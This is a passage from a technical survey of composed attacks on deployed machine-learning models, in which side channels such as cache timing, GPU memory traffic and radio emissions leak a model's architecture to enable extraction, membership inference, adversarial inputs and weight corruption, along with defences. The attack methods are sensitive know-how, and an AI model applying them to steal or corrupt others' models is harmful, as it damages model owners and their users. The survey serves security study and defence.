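# Combining side channels with algorithmic attacks on deployed machine learning

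## What attacks on models assume about the attacker

A machine learning model in commercial use is both a mathematical function and a program running on a physical machine, and attackers can target either. Algorithmic attacks use the model's inputs, outputs or training data, and they work the same way whatever machine the model runs on. System attacks exploit the software and hardware that run the model. Many of these use a side channel, which is information that leaks from how a computation runs (its timing, memory use, power draw, radio emissions or traffic) rather than from its intended output.

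Research on the two kinds of attack developed largely separately. *Security for Machine Learning-based Software Systems* (Chen and Babar, 2022) collected 52 papers on threats to such software, of which 15 dealt with attacks on data, 30 with attacks on models and only 7 with attacks on the surrounding system. In their survey *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues (2024) argued that studying the layers separately hides a class of threat, which they call the cross-layer attack. A plainer name is composed attack, since one step (usually against the system) supplies what a later step (usually against the model) needs.

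How much a combined attack matters depends on what each of its steps assumes about the attacker. These can be knowledge assumptions, about what the attacker knows about the model, or access assumptions, about what the attacker can reach, such as a query interface, a shared processor or the device itself.

### A function on a shared machine

Write the model as $f_\theta$. It takes an input $x$, say an image or a passage of text, and passes it through a series of layers. The architecture is the kinds, order, sizes and connections of those layers. The weights $\theta$ are the numbers that training has set inside them. For a model that picks among possible answers, the last layer produces one number per answer, the logit $z_i$, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities:

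$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Logits and probabilities are both called scores. A language model computes scores for the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words) at every step of its reply.

A customer of a cloud service sends $x$ and receives an answer, but not the model's architecture or weights. The computation uses processors, caches (small, fast memories that hold recently used data), main memory and the connections between them, and it calls software libraries that other programs also call. Cloud operators run several customers' workloads on the same hardware because idle machines cost money. An attacker's program can therefore end up on the same physical machine as the victim's, which is called co-location.

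The usual terms for what an attacker sees don't cover any of this hardware. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes three settings only by what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the whole model and, in this taxonomy, the training data. A black-box attacker can send queries and read the answers but knows nothing else. A grey-box attacker is anywhere in between, and might know the architecture but not the weights. White-box assumptions are very strong, and researchers make them mainly to test a system against the worst case. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical because they need only the interface that any ordinary user has.

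Black-box access covers a range, because services differ in how much they return. Some return scores, while others return only the chosen answer (the hard-label setting). Language model services often fall in between and return the probabilities of the few most likely tokens. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) describes this range with one parameter $m$, the number of tokens whose probabilities the service reveals, from $m=0$ (text alone) to the whole vocabulary.

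Most services expose little more than the model's output. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a test of all 813 model endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace that forwards requests to many providers. Of the 710 that answered, 164 (23%) returned log-probabilities on request, typically for 20 tokens but for as few as 5 at some providers. These figures count endpoints on one marketplace and don't measure shares of all traffic, but they suggest that an attacker who needs scores will often lack them.

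Even a few returned token probabilities can reveal much about a prediction. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (2026) proves that when the returned probabilities are properly normalised, the attacker's uncertainty about that one prediction shrinks to the probability mass of the hidden tokens. If the visible tokens' probabilities add up to 0.98, only the division of the last 0.02 remains unknown.

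### What four kinds of attack need to know

An adversarial input is an ordinary input with a small change $\delta$ that makes the model answer wrongly. In the white-box setting, the attacker looks for the smallest $\delta$ that makes $f_\theta(x+\delta)$ the answer they want. They do this by following the gradient, which measures how the model's error responds to each number in the input. Computing the gradient requires both the architecture and the weights, because it means working backwards through every layer. Without them, an attacker who sees scores can estimate the gradient by comparing the scores of slightly different inputs. In the hard-label setting, where the attacker sees only the answer, they can still search along the boundary where it changes. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically need under 1,000 queries. The attack is therefore still possible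 without knowledge of the model, but it is slower and easier to notice.

Composed attacks rely heavily on another method, in which the attacker builds a surrogate model to stand in for the victim, computes gradients on it, and sends the resulting input to the real service. This works because of transfer, the tendency of an adversarial input made on one model to fool another. Transfer is not guaranteed, and one study that Vassilev and colleagues cite traced it to two factors, the target's own vulnerability and the complexity of the surrogate. Knowing the victim's architecture would help an attacker who might otherwise guess badly what kind of network to build.

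Model extraction means copying a model through its answers. The attacker sends many queries, records the replies and trains a new model on the pairs, which requires choosing an architecture for the copy. Exact recovery by queries is impossible in general, because reordering the units inside a layer, along with their connections, changes the positions of the weights but none of the answers, so no query can tell the two versions apart. Vassilev and colleagues summarise results showing that extracting even a functionally equivalent copy is NP-hard, so no efficient method for all cases is known or expected. Particular cases can be much easier. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* cites 2024 work that used algebra to recover the output projection layer, the final matrix that produces the logits, from commercial services. Most practical attackers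 would settle for a copy that performs about as well as the original.

Membership inference means deciding whether a given record was in the training data. The simplest method works because training lowers the model's loss on its training examples. For a record $x$ with correct answer $y$, the loss is usually $-\log p_y$, and the attacker guesses "member" if it falls below a threshold. The attacker therefore needs $p_y$, the model's score for the correct answer. In stronger methods, the attacker trains shadow models, which are surrogates fitted with and without the record, to learn how scores differ between the two cases. This also requires data resembling the original training set and a decision about what sort of model to train. Some versions of membership inference work in the hard-label setting too.

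Weight corruption changes the model itself. It is a type of fault attack, which alters stored or computed values, for example by flipping bits in memory. The best-known method is Rowhammer, which exploits a fault in memory chips where repeated access to some rows flips bits in neighbouring ones. The effect depends on which bit flips. In the common 32-bit format, flipping the lowest bit of a weight of 0.5 changes it by less than one part in a million, while flipping the highest exponent bit turns it into a number with 39 digits. Banerjee and colleagues note that many large models tolerate stray flips well, especially in early layers. An attacker who wants a particular effect therefore needs to know the weights, at least approximately, and where they are in physical memory.

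### Leaks and faults

Side-channel and fault attacks are often grouped together. NIST's glossary entry for *side channel* covers inferring information about a secret from a program's execution time or memory, or from physical effects such as power consumption and electromagnetic emanations. MITRE's *Side-Channel Attack* entry is broader, covering both passive channels, where the attacker only observes, and active ones, where the attacker induces faults to flip bits or skip checks. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2026) makes the same distinction.

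For composed attacks it is better to keep the words apart, because information moves in opposite directions. A side channel carries knowledge out of the machine. A fault attack puts a change in, and usually consumes knowledge in order to do so. (The division is not perfectly clean. Researchers have also used Rowhammer to read neighbouring memory, by watching which bits flip.)

Mohammadi and colleagues group the leaks that researchers have exploited in deep learning hardware into six sources: caches, memory access patterns, timing, power, electromagnetic emissions, and delays when a GPU switches between customers' programs. Attackers have used these leaks to try to recover the model's architecture, its weights or users' inputs.

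### The argument for composition

Banerjee and colleagues argue from two premises. The first is that system attacks, especially those on hardware, often reveal only part of a model, such as its architecture. The second is that algorithmic attacks often presume white-box or grey-box knowledge that an outsider could obtain only through such a partial leak. If both premises hold, a system attack can make realistic an algorithmic attack that would otherwise be mainly theoretical.

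Decent evidence suggests that leaks tend to be partial. Eight of the 22 entries in the survey's table of hardware attacks expose only the architecture. Mohammadi and colleagues give a reason to expect this. A neural network may hold billions of weights whose leakage varies from layer to layer, whereas a cryptographic key, the traditional target of side channels, is short and of fixed length. A network's architecture also takes far less information to describe than its weights.

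The survey's main example is model extraction from a cloud service. The attacker learns the layer structure from hardware activity, then trains candidate copies on the service's replies until one matches the victim's accuracy. The attacker needs access to the hardware to learn the structure, but only needs to query the service after that. Banerjee and colleagues add that the same approach could be used for membership inference, and they outline other cases for services built from several models and tools.

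The survey describes the training step as an attack with white-box assumptions, but an attacker who has only the architecture is in a grey-box position, because they still have to find every weight. The survey also predicts that one of the copies will ultimately reach the victim's accuracy, but the hardness results above are a reason not to assume it will. Because the survey assembles its cases from attacks that other papers published separately, only experiments on a particular combination can show how well it works.

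The combination can also work in reverse, with an algorithm providing the information that a hardware attack needs. In the survey's bit-flip case, an algorithm searches the model for the critical bits, and a fault attack then flips them.

### Four levels of access

Banerjee and colleagues rank attackers by four levels of access, from the weakest to the strongest:

1. Remote software access. The attacker reaches the service over a network, through the same interface as any customer, and can affect its execution only indirectly, by crafting inputs or by competing for resources.
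2. Privileged software access. The attacker controls the operating system, the firmware or the hypervisor (the software that divides one machine among several customers). Dishonest cloud administrators belong here, as do outsiders who have exploited a flaw to gain an administrator's rights. Trusted execution environments, processor features that encrypt and isolate a workload from the rest of the machine and its operator, exist largely because of this attacker.
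3. Digital hardware access. The attacker observes the hardware by means of software, for instance through performance counters (built-in tallies of events such as memory reads) or through contention for shared components. In public clouds this goes with co-location.
4. Physical hardware access. The attacker has the device in hand and can dump its memory, use its debug ports or attach instruments. This is common for models on phones, cameras and other equipment that the model's owner does not control.

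This ranking is approximate. A customer who rents space on a shared machine may be able to time the cache without administrator rights, so digital hardware access does not always include the privileged software access ranked below it. Attackers can also move up the ranking. *Cascade* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) reduces the scheme to three classes (remote, privileged and hardware) and describes how a remote attacker might gain privileges through a software flaw, then use them to reach counters and precise timers. The shorter list is simpler but merges digital with physical access, and for a cloud service, renting space on a machine is very different from being able to touch it.

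### Trading knowledge for access

Banerjee and colleagues say that combining attacks can reduce the assumptions that an isolated attack requires. However, other assumptions replace them. When the first step is a leak, the combined attack replaces an assumption about what the attacker knows with one about what the attacker can access. Other combinations relax an access assumption. In one of the survey's cases, the second step requires the attacker to add entries to a knowledge database, and an SQL injection (a database command hidden in ordinary input) lets an unprivileged attacker do so. Similarly, an attacker who starts with remote access can gain access to counters and timers. Both cases assume that the system has an exploitable software flaw.

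For attacks built on a leak, a little notation makes the exchange visible. Suppose the system step requires knowledge $K_1$ and access $A_1$ and leaks the information $L$, while the algorithmic step requires knowledge $K_2$ and access $A_2$. The whole attack then requires

$$\text{knowledge } K_1 \cup (K_2 \setminus L), \qquad \text{access } A_1 \cup A_2.$$

The leak reduces what the attacker must know about the model beforehand, but the access required stays the same or grows. The side channel also requires prior knowledge of its own, $K_1$, which is easy to overlook. For example, an attacker who watches a shared cache must know which software library the victim uses to interpret the observations.

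The access requirement is easier to meet because the attacker does not need all the access at once. An attacker who has shared a machine with the victim long enough to learn the model's architecture can leave the machine and carry out the rest of the attack through the public interface, as long as the provider keeps the same model in service.

The table shows the exchange for the attacks described above. The leaks come from Banerjee and colleagues' catalogue, except the interception of GPU traffic, which *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) describes.

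| Attack | Missing knowledge | Leak that could supply it | Access the leak requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial inputs made on a surrogate | Architecture | Cache timing on a shared processor | Digital hardware |
| Extraction by training a copy | Architecture | Hardware activity counts, or electromagnetic and power traces | Digital hardware for the counts, physical hardware for the traces |
| Membership inference with shadow models | Architecture | Contention on shared memory connections | Digital hardware |
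| Targeted weight corruption | Weights | Reading of neighbouring memory rows through Rowhammer | Digital hardware |
| Any white-box attack | Architecture and weights | Unencrypted traffic between processor and GPU | Physical hardware |

The attacker in the last row gains little from combining attacks. An attacker who can read the entire model off the wire has already extracted it, and can compute gradients on the stolen copy without a surrogate. The same goes for cold-boot attacks, which read what remains in memory chips after a restart. Banerjee and colleagues consider physical access to a commercial cloud service infeasible, so their extraction case starts from the architecture. Combining attacks helps most when the attacker has enough access to learn something about the model but not everything. How many real attackers are in that position depends on the deployment.

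An attack can fail even when the attacker has the right level of access. *Detokenization Leaks* (2026) compares side-channel attacks on language models that run on a user's own machine, and lists each attack's assumptions about the model separately from its assumptions about the system. Some of these attacks rely on observing lookups in the embedding layer, the table that turns tokens into vectors, while it is in main memory. When the whole model fits on the GPU, which is common for local use, the embedding layer is there too, so an attacker monitoring the CPU has no lookups to observe.

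## Recovering a model's architecture from the hardware it runs on

An attacker who can only query a model can still learn a little about its architecture. Oh and colleagues train a large set of candidate networks, record how each responds to the same inputs, and then train another model (a meta-model) to guess an unknown network's architecture from its responses. Hong, Davinroy and colleagues (2018), in *Security Analysis of Deep Neural Networks Operating in the Presence of Cache Side-Channel Attacks*, report that preparing 10,000 candidates took 40 GPU-days, even though all were variants of LeNet, a small network from 1998. Hu, Liang and colleagues, in *DeepSniffer*, add that the search took the number and types of layers as given. It also becomes unmanageable for newer networks whose layers branch and rejoin, because there are too many possible designs.

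For language models, queries can reveal one architectural number exactly. The last step of such a model multiplies a vector $h$ of $d$ numbers, the hidden state, by an output matrix $W$ that has one row for every token in the vocabulary:

$$z = Wh$$

A vocabulary might contain 50,000 tokens while the model's hidden dimension $d$ is only a few thousand. The logit vector $z$ has 50,000 entries, but every $z$ the model can produce is a linear combination of the $d$ columns of $W$. An attacker who collects more than $d$ full logit vectors can learn $d$ by finding that at most $d$ of them are linearly independent. The 2024 work that recovered the output projection layer of commercial services also yields $d$, because it is one of that matrix's dimensions. The calculation needs scores, or some means of reconstructing them, and does not reveal how many layers come before the last one.

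With queries alone, an attacker can therefore either guess among small candidate architectures or recover a single dimension. Hardware leaks can reveal much more, because the machine has to compute every layer.

### Why computation betrays structure

Most of a neural network's computation is multiplying large matrices, and the architecture fixes their sizes. The weights and the user's input change the numbers inside the matrices, but not how many multiplications the processor performs or how large they are. An observer who can time the computation can therefore learn about the architecture without seeing the weights or the input.

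The clearest case is the convolutional layer, the main component of many image-recognition networks. Its input is a stack of grids called channels (a colour photograph has three, for red, green and blue). The layer slides a set of small filters, or kernels, across the stack, and each filter produces one number at each position. The numbers from one filter form one output channel, which the next layer takes as an input channel.

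Software libraries commonly turn this sliding operation into a single matrix multiplication, because processors do those very efficiently. Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas (2018), in *Cache Telepathy*, set out how the sizes correspond. The library multiplies an $m \times k$ matrix by a $k \times n$ matrix, where

- $m$ is the number of output positions,
- $k$ is the kernel area times the number of input channels, and
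- $n$ is the number of output channels.

If the kernel is a square of side $R$ and the previous layer has $C$ output channels, then $k = R^2 C$, and

$$R = \sqrt{k / C}.$$

Suppose an attacker learns that $k = 576$ and that the previous layer has 64 output channels. The kernel area is $576/64 = 9$, so the kernel is 3×3. If the previous layer had 16 output channels, the same $k$ would mean a 6×6 kernel, so the attacker has to work through the network in order. They can start at the first layer because the number of channels in the input image is public.

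The attacker can also find the number of layers by counting the matrix multiplications, allowing for the way a convolutional layer repeats its multiplication for each input in a batch. If $m$ drops by a factor of four from one layer to the next, the width and height of the grid have been halved. The cause could be a pooling layer, which summarises each small patch by one number, or a stride, which makes the filter skip positions. The attacker can't use the matrix sizes to distinguish pooling from a stride, or a 2×4 kernel from a 1×8 one, although kernels in practice are nearly always square.

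The attacker still has to measure $m$, $k$ and $n$, and an optimisation makes this possible. A processor's caches are much smaller than these matrices, so the library cuts each matrix into blocks that fit and handles them in turn. If the block size along one dimension is $P$, the number of blocks is

$$b = \lceil m/P \rceil,$$

that is, $m/P$ rounded up. The block size is public in open-source libraries, and researchers have worked it out for a closed one.

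Take a layer with 56×56 = 3,136 output positions and a library with a block size of 500 (a number invented for the example). The library needs seven blocks. An attacker who counts seven knows only that $m$ lies between 3,001 and 3,500, but timing narrows the range. In the library that Yan and colleagues studied most closely, the last two blocks share the remainder equally, so each of them takes less time than a full block. If a full block takes time $t_{\text{full}}$ and a short one takes $t_{\text{short}}$, then

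$$m \approx (b-2)P + 2P\,\frac{t_{\text{short}}}{t_{\text{full}}}.$$

In the example, the short blocks take about 63.6% as long as the full ones, which gives $2{,}500 + 636 = 3{,}136$. The method fails when a dimension is no more than twice the block size. There is then no full block to compare with, so the attacker gets only a range for that dimension.

### Counting blocks through a shared cache

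Cores on the same processor chip usually share their largest cache, and two well-known techniques let one program detect what another is doing there. In Flush+Reload, the attacker and the victim share a single copy of a software library in memory. The attacker evicts a piece of that library from the cache, waits, and times how long it takes to load again. A quick load means the victim has used that piece in the meantime. In Prime+Probe, which needs no shared copy, the attacker fills part of the cache with its own data and later checks whether the victim's activity has pushed any of it out. Prime+Probe works in more situations than Flush+Reload but produces a noisier signal.

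Yan and colleagues used both to watch the routines that copy blocks into place and multiply them. These routines run in a regular pattern, and the number of repetitions gives the block counts. They attacked two standard image classifiers: VGG-16, a simple chain of 16 layers, and ResNet-50, which has about 50 layers and includes shortcuts that add one layer's output to that of a later layer. The addition takes time, so a shortcut lengthens the pause between two multiplications. The two layers it joins must have outputs of the same size.

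The attack always found $n$ with negligible error, but for many of the middle layers of ResNet-50, where the matrices are small, it gave only ranges for $m$ and $k$. Arithmetic often narrowed a range to one value. In one layer, $k$ lay between 68 and 384, and the attack had measured 118 output channels in the layer before. Since $k$ must be 118 times the square of the kernel width, it could only be 118 (the next possibility is 472), and the kernel had to be 1×1.

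Yan and colleagues allowed 32 possible numbers of filters and 11 kernel sizes, which gives 352 options per convolutional layer. VGG-16 has five distinct kinds of convolutional layer, so an attacker who already knew the number and types of layers would face $352^5$, or about $5.4 \times 10^{12}$, combinations. *Cache Telepathy* (Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas, 2020), the later conference version, reports how many candidates remained after the attack. OpenBLAS is an open-source library for matrix arithmetic, and MKL is Intel's closed-source equivalent.

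| Attack | Library | Candidates for VGG-16 | Candidates for ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Either | over $5.4 \times 10^{12}$ | over $6 \times 10^{46}$ |
| Flush+Reload | OpenBLAS | 16 | 512 |
| Prime+Probe | OpenBLAS | 16 | 512 |
| Flush+Reload | MKL | 64 | 6,144 |
| Prime+Probe | MKL | 1,936 | $5.7 \times 10^{15}$ |

The initial number of candidate architectures depends heavily on how one counts them. The 2018 version of the paper gave over $10^{35}$ for VGG-16 because it treated every layer as a separate choice, not just the five distinct kinds of layer. Both versions reduce the candidates to 16 for OpenBLAS, and the number that remains matters more to an attacker than the size of the reduction. The reduced sets also depend on conventions, such as filter counts in multiples of 64, so they might not include a network that breaks those conventions.

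The attacker must then find the right candidate, normally by training each one and comparing it with the victim. At two GPU-days per candidate and about $3 an hour, 16 candidates would cost about $2,000, 512 about $74,000 and 6,144 over $884,000. Prime+Probe against ResNet-50 on MKL leaves too many candidates for anyone to afford the search, because MKL uses a different method to multiply small matrices, which Prime+Probe can't follow. Most operators choose a library for speed, but that choice can determine whether the attack works.

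The experiments ran on a Dell workstation with a four-core Intel Xeon E3 processor. The attacking program and the victim were separate processes under the same operating system. This setup counts as digital hardware access in the earlier ranking, but it favours the attacker more than a public cloud does, where customers usually have separate virtual machines. Yan and colleagues did not test the attack across virtual machines, but they expect it to work there because other researchers have made both cache techniques work in many settings. The attack also requires the multiplications to run on the CPU, not on a GPU.

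### Recognising a known network from library calls

Many deployed models use a published architecture, sometimes with published weights in most layers. An attacker who suspects this may only have to tell one known design from another, and does not need to measure matrix sizes.

Hong and colleagues built their DeepRecon attack around this idea. It also uses Flush+Reload, but at a higher level of the software. The framework that runs the network (TensorFlow, in their tests) calls a different function for each kind of operation, such as convolution, pooling or activation. By detecting when the victim calls each function, the attacker can count operations of eight kinds and learn their order. The attacker needs an ordinary user account on the victim's machine and must share the victim's copy of TensorFlow, but sends no queries to the model.

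On a laptop with an Intel i7 processor, the attack recovered a fairly accurate list of the model's operations from a single observed prediction. According to the paper's table, it made on average 1.1 errors among 62 operations for VGG-19 and 2.3 among 173 for ResNet-50, though the paper's text gives 2.6 and 3.1. The errors fell in different places on each run, and Hong and colleagues found no pattern that would let an attacker filter them out.

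Reconstruction then relied on prior knowledge of the network families. ResNets use two kinds of block, one with three convolutions and the other with four, so counting the convolutions between merge points identifies each block. Once the attacker recognises ResNet-50, they can look up the sizes of all its layers, which DeepRecon never measured. If an operator changed the layers' widths but kept their order, the network would presumably look the same to the attacker.

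Hong and colleagues automated the recognition by training decision trees on 50 observations of each of 13 image networks. The best tree identified every network correctly, but the average accuracy across the five train-and-test splits was 90.5%. The average is the fairer figure because an attacker would not know in advance which tree would perform best. Accuracy averaged 99.4% on the easier task of identifying which of five broader families a network belonged to. Such a classifier will also assign one of its 13 labels to any network, even one whose design is not in its training data.

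DeepRecon can extract something further if the attacker watches the victim during training. Companies often take a public pre-trained model and retrain only its last few layers, leaving the rest frozen. TensorFlow calls a particular function whenever it updates a layer, so the number of calls shows how many layers are changing. An attacker who recognises the public model and knows which layers stayed frozen can download the weights for those layers. Hong and colleagues found no way to read the weights from the cache itself, because the framework performs the same operations whatever their values are. (Other channels do leak weights, which a later section takes up.)

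Hong and colleagues argue that DeepRecon works whatever hardware the model uses, because the framework's functions run on the CPU even when a GPU does the arithmetic. This is an advantage over counting blocks, but all their measurements come from one laptop. The victim also has to share a machine and a library with the attacker in either case.

### Reading layers from memory traffic

A GPU runs each layer as one or more short routines, which are hard to match to layers. The same convolution may use different routines in different models, or even at different times in one model, because the software picks the routine with the shortest estimated running time. An attacker who watches the GPU sees a sequence of bursts of activity without knowing where one layer ends and the next begins.

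Hu and colleagues treated recovering the architecture as a translation problem in their 2020 attack, DeepSniffer. The attacker records how long each routine ran and how much data it read from and wrote to memory. A classifier using only these figures mislabelled about 30% of the routines on average, and over half of them in deeper networks. But the order of layers in a network follows common patterns. For example, two kinds of layer that each perform a linear transformation rarely follow one another directly, and an activation function usually comes after a convolution. Hu and colleagues therefore borrowed a method from speech recognition, where software combines the sound of each syllable with knowledge of which words tend to follow which. Their decoder uses the whole sequence of measurements to pick the list of layers that best explains it.

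They generated 8,500 random networks, used 80% to train the decoder and the rest to validate it, and tested it on established designs including VGG, ResNet and NASNet (a network whose layout came from an automated search). The attacker does not need to know the victim model's family in advance, whereas both cache attacks assume some of this knowledge. To prepare the attack, however, the attacker needs a comparable GPU and enough labelled examples from it.

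The layer sequence does not show how the layers connect. During a prediction, the input and the weights do not change, and the only data that the GPU writes to memory and later reads back are the outputs that one layer passes to another. If a layer reads from an address that an earlier layer wrote to, the two must be connected. This test works well for layers that join several branches, because their inputs have usually dropped out of the cache by the time the GPU needs them. The GPU must then fetch them from main memory, where an observer can see the request. More than 98% of the reads by layers that add branches together missed the cache.

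The attacker also lacks the layer sizes. ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, misses the cache on more than 98% of its reads, so the amount of data it reads from memory is close to the size of the previous layer's output. The attacker can look for dimensions consistent with that amount. Several combinations may fit, and DeepSniffer picks one at random. Hu and colleagues did not try to recover exact sizes, but they still found that the recovered designs made adversarial inputs much more effective.

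In DeepSniffer, Hu and colleagues assume that the attacker has physical possession of a device containing the victim's model, such as a car or camera they have bought, and can use what they learn against every other device with the same model. In the weaker of their two scenarios, the attacker uses electromagnetic emissions to measure the amount of memory traffic, which is enough to recover networks whose layers form a simple chain. In the stronger one, the attacker taps the connection between the GPU and its memory and also sees addresses, which are needed to recover branching networks.

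Hu and colleagues ran the victim networks on an Nvidia K40, a data-centre GPU from 2013, and emulated such a tap with the GPU's built-in performance counters. Their results are good evidence that the decoder can interpret memory traffic once an attacker has it, but weaker evidence about how cleanly an attacker could capture that traffic from a modern device.

### Radio emissions at a distance

*Peering Inside the Black-Box* (Xiao, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes ModelSpy, an attack that avoids the conspicuous steps of tapping a circuit board or sharing a processor with the victim. The attacker needs an antenna and a radio receiver, small enough to fit in a backpack, within a few metres of the victim's computer. ModelSpy is hard to place in the earlier ranking of access because the attacker must be physically nearby but neither touches the machine nor runs a program on it.

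The attack works much like AM radio. A GPU's clocks and voltage regulators constantly give off radio waves, and the strength of the waves varies with how hard the GPU is using its memory. If $s_{\text{carrier}}(t)$ is the constant emission and $s_{\text{DNN}}(t)$ is the memory activity that the network causes, the received signal is roughly

$$s_{\text{EM}}(t) = s_{\text{carrier}}(t) \cdot s_{\text{DNN}}(t).$$

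Different layers use memory in different patterns, so the signal's strength rises and falls in steps as the GPU moves between layers. Xiao and colleagues trained a neural network to label each moment of the signal with a layer type and estimate each layer's settings, such as its kernel size. Captures lasted 0.12 seconds on average.

#### The profiling it needed

Training such a decoder requires labelled examples, and labelling radio recordings by hand would take far too long. Xiao and colleagues avoided most of that work by using the radio signal's resemblance to the GPU's memory activity. They ran a profiler on their own machine to record memory use together with the current layer, trained the decoder on these records, and then adjusted it with a much smaller set of radio recordings.

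They prepared 2,820 architectures, including variants of AlexNet, VGG, ResNet and the language model BERT, along with randomly generated networks. They collected profiler records from 2,300 of these and radio recordings for the final adjustment from another 260, and held out the remaining 260 to test the decoder. They repeated this on five Nvidia consumer cards, the RTX 3060, 3060 Ti, 3070, 4060 and 4060 Ti, for a total of 141,000 runs. The profiler step raised the average accuracy of the layer labels from 92.5% to 97.6%.

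#### What 97.6% means

ModelSpy's headline figure of 97.6% is the share of moments in the signal that it labelled correctly, with the antenna one metre away by default, not the share of architectures it recovered correctly. Long layers fill more of the signal, so they count for more in this figure, and the layers ModelSpy most often mislabelled were mainly short or rare.

A more useful measure for an attacker is the number of layers that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to correct the recovered list, divided by the true number of layers. This averaged 0.14 across the test networks. It was below 0.1 for AlexNet, VGG and BERT variants, but 0.15 for ResNet-50 and 0.20 for ResNet-101, or about one correction for every five layers. An earlier method, designed for a sensor within millimetres of the GPU's power cable, scored 0.49 on the same radio recordings.

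ModelSpy also estimated 94.0% of the layer settings correctly, which still leaves errors in a deep network. If a network had 50 such settings and the errors were independent, the chance of getting all 50 right would be $0.94^{50}$, or under 5%.

Small errors may not matter much for some purposes. Xiao and colleagues reconstructed four image classifiers from their emissions and trained the copies on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, where they came within one percentage point of the originals' accuracy. But the copies were trained with the same data and settings as the originals, which an attacker would rarely have, and quite different networks can reach similar accuracy on CIFAR-10. Adversarial inputs provide better evidence that the recovered architecture is useful, because those made on it succeeded roughly 20 percentage points more often than those made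 on an ensemble of standard networks.

#### Distance, walls and unfamiliar hardware

Tests of other conditions used a single card, the RTX 3060 Ti. At five metres, ModelSpy still labelled 86.7% of the signal correctly and got 81.7% of the settings right. Xiao and colleagues put the working limit at six metres, and at seven the labelling accuracy fell to 42.3%. Walls made little difference, and behind concrete the accuracy of the settings fell only from 88.4% to 85.7%.

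Unfamiliar hardware and software were a bigger obstacle. A decoder trained on one generation of cards and tested on the other labelled 70.5% of the signal correctly on average, compared with 85.5% or 91.6% for different cards within one generation. A decoder trained on networks running in PyTorch reached only 66.9% when the victim used TensorFlow, although training on both frameworks restored accuracy to 95%. ModelSpy therefore does not strictly require the attacker to know the victim's GPU and software, but it works much better with this prior knowledge, which is $K_1$ in the earlier notation. Layer designs missing from the training data, such as kernels with an even width, were also hard to recover.

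Xiao and colleagues show that larger language models also leave visible patterns in the radio signal, but BERT is the only language model in their accuracy results. Large models often run on several GPUs, whose emissions overlap. Xiao and colleagues suggest using several antennas to separate the overlapping signals and leave this to future work.

### Defences and the leaks they leave

The most direct defence against counting blocks would be to stop using blocks, but this would make multiplication very slow. A milder change is to remove one of the library's optimisations, so that the pattern of routines reveals less information. In 2018 Yan and colleagues expected this to make $k$ and $n$ difficult to recover precisely, but in the 2020 version of their paper they concluded that it would only slightly increase the difficulty.

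Operators can instead protect the cache. Flush+Reload stops working if programs no longer share copies of libraries in memory, but Prime+Probe still works. Cache partitioning blocks both by giving each program its own part of the shared cache, and some Intel processors already support it. Partitioning leaves the victim's library with less cache, so the library needs smaller blocks. Yan and colleagues expect some loss of speed but do not measure it. Partitioning does not hide memory traffic or radio emissions, which arise outside the cache.

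Hong and colleagues measured the overhead of two software defences against DeepRecon. In the first, a tiny decoy network runs alongside the real one and calls the same functions, so the attacker can't tell which network made a call. The average number of errors in the attacker's counts rose from 2.9 to between 1,282 and 2,211. A prediction by ResNet-50 took 23.79 to 26.26 seconds instead of 17.88, depending on the decoy. That is 33% to 47% longer, which few commercial services would accept, though Hong and colleagues describe it as only 5.91 to 8.38 extra seconds.

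The error totals also overstate the protection. A decoy hides only the operations that it performs or sets off. With the smallest decoy, which had a single convolutional layer, the attacker still counted 47 ReLU operations on average, when the true number was 49. The ReLU count was the most informative attribute when Hong and colleagues trained their classifiers to tell the 13 networks apart. A decoy with a ReLU layer hid that count with almost the same overhead, but the counts of pooling and fully connected layers stayed accurate with every decoy. The tests also did not include an attacker who knew about the decoy and tried to subtract its calls, which repeat in a regular pattern.

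The second defence changes the network itself. It adds layers that leave the size of the data unchanged and splits some paths into several that the program runs in random order. Hong and colleagues applied it to the first three of ResNet-50's 16 blocks. The attacker's errors rose to about 28, and the time per prediction to 24.03 seconds. It caused far fewer errors than the decoys for a similar slowdown, but these errors are harder to remove because the network actually performs the extra operations. The altered structure would also show up in radio or memory measurements, so this defence might give some protection against attacks other than DeepRecon, though none of these studies tested that.

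Encrypting the GPU's memory would not stop DeepSniffer, because the attack uses the amount of memory traffic and its addresses, not its contents. Restricting access to performance counters blocks the method Hu and colleagues used in their experiments, which matters on shared machines where an attacker could otherwise read the counters through software. A physical tap on the memory connection would still work. To defeat a tap, the operator would have to disguise the traffic, for instance by adding meaningless reads and writes, which would take up memory bandwidth the model needs. Restricting the counters would not hinder ModelSpy, because the attacker runs the profiler only on their own machine.

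Xiao and colleagues suggest two countermeasures against attacks that use radio emissions, but did not measure the overhead of either. One is to run dummy predictions on the same GPU, which could slow the real ones considerably. The other is to jam the signal. When they placed a busy WiFi access point one metre from the victim, the share of correct labels fell by 8.7 percentage points, and at two metres it hardly changed. Ordinary interference is therefore not enough, and a stronger jammer would have to cover a wide band that WiFi also uses. Manufacturers already spread GPU clock signals over a range of frequencies to reduce interference, but the emissions remain detectable from several metres away.

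Keeping people away from the machine is a simpler measure. Walls had little effect on ModelSpy's accuracy, but it fell steeply between five and seven metres, which suggests that a locked room helps only if it is large enough to keep an attacker that far away. In a preliminary test, Xiao and colleagues got the attack to work from more than ten metres with a dish antenna, which would be much harder to hide.

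## Crafting adversarial inputs with leaked architectures and scores

An attacker crafting adversarial inputs can use a leaked architecture to build a surrogate closer to the victim model, or use leaked scores to estimate the victim's own gradient. Both approaches have worked in experiments. However, attackers with no leak have become much better at fooling commercial models, which makes it harder to tell how much a leak helps.

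### Borrowing a surrogate's gradient

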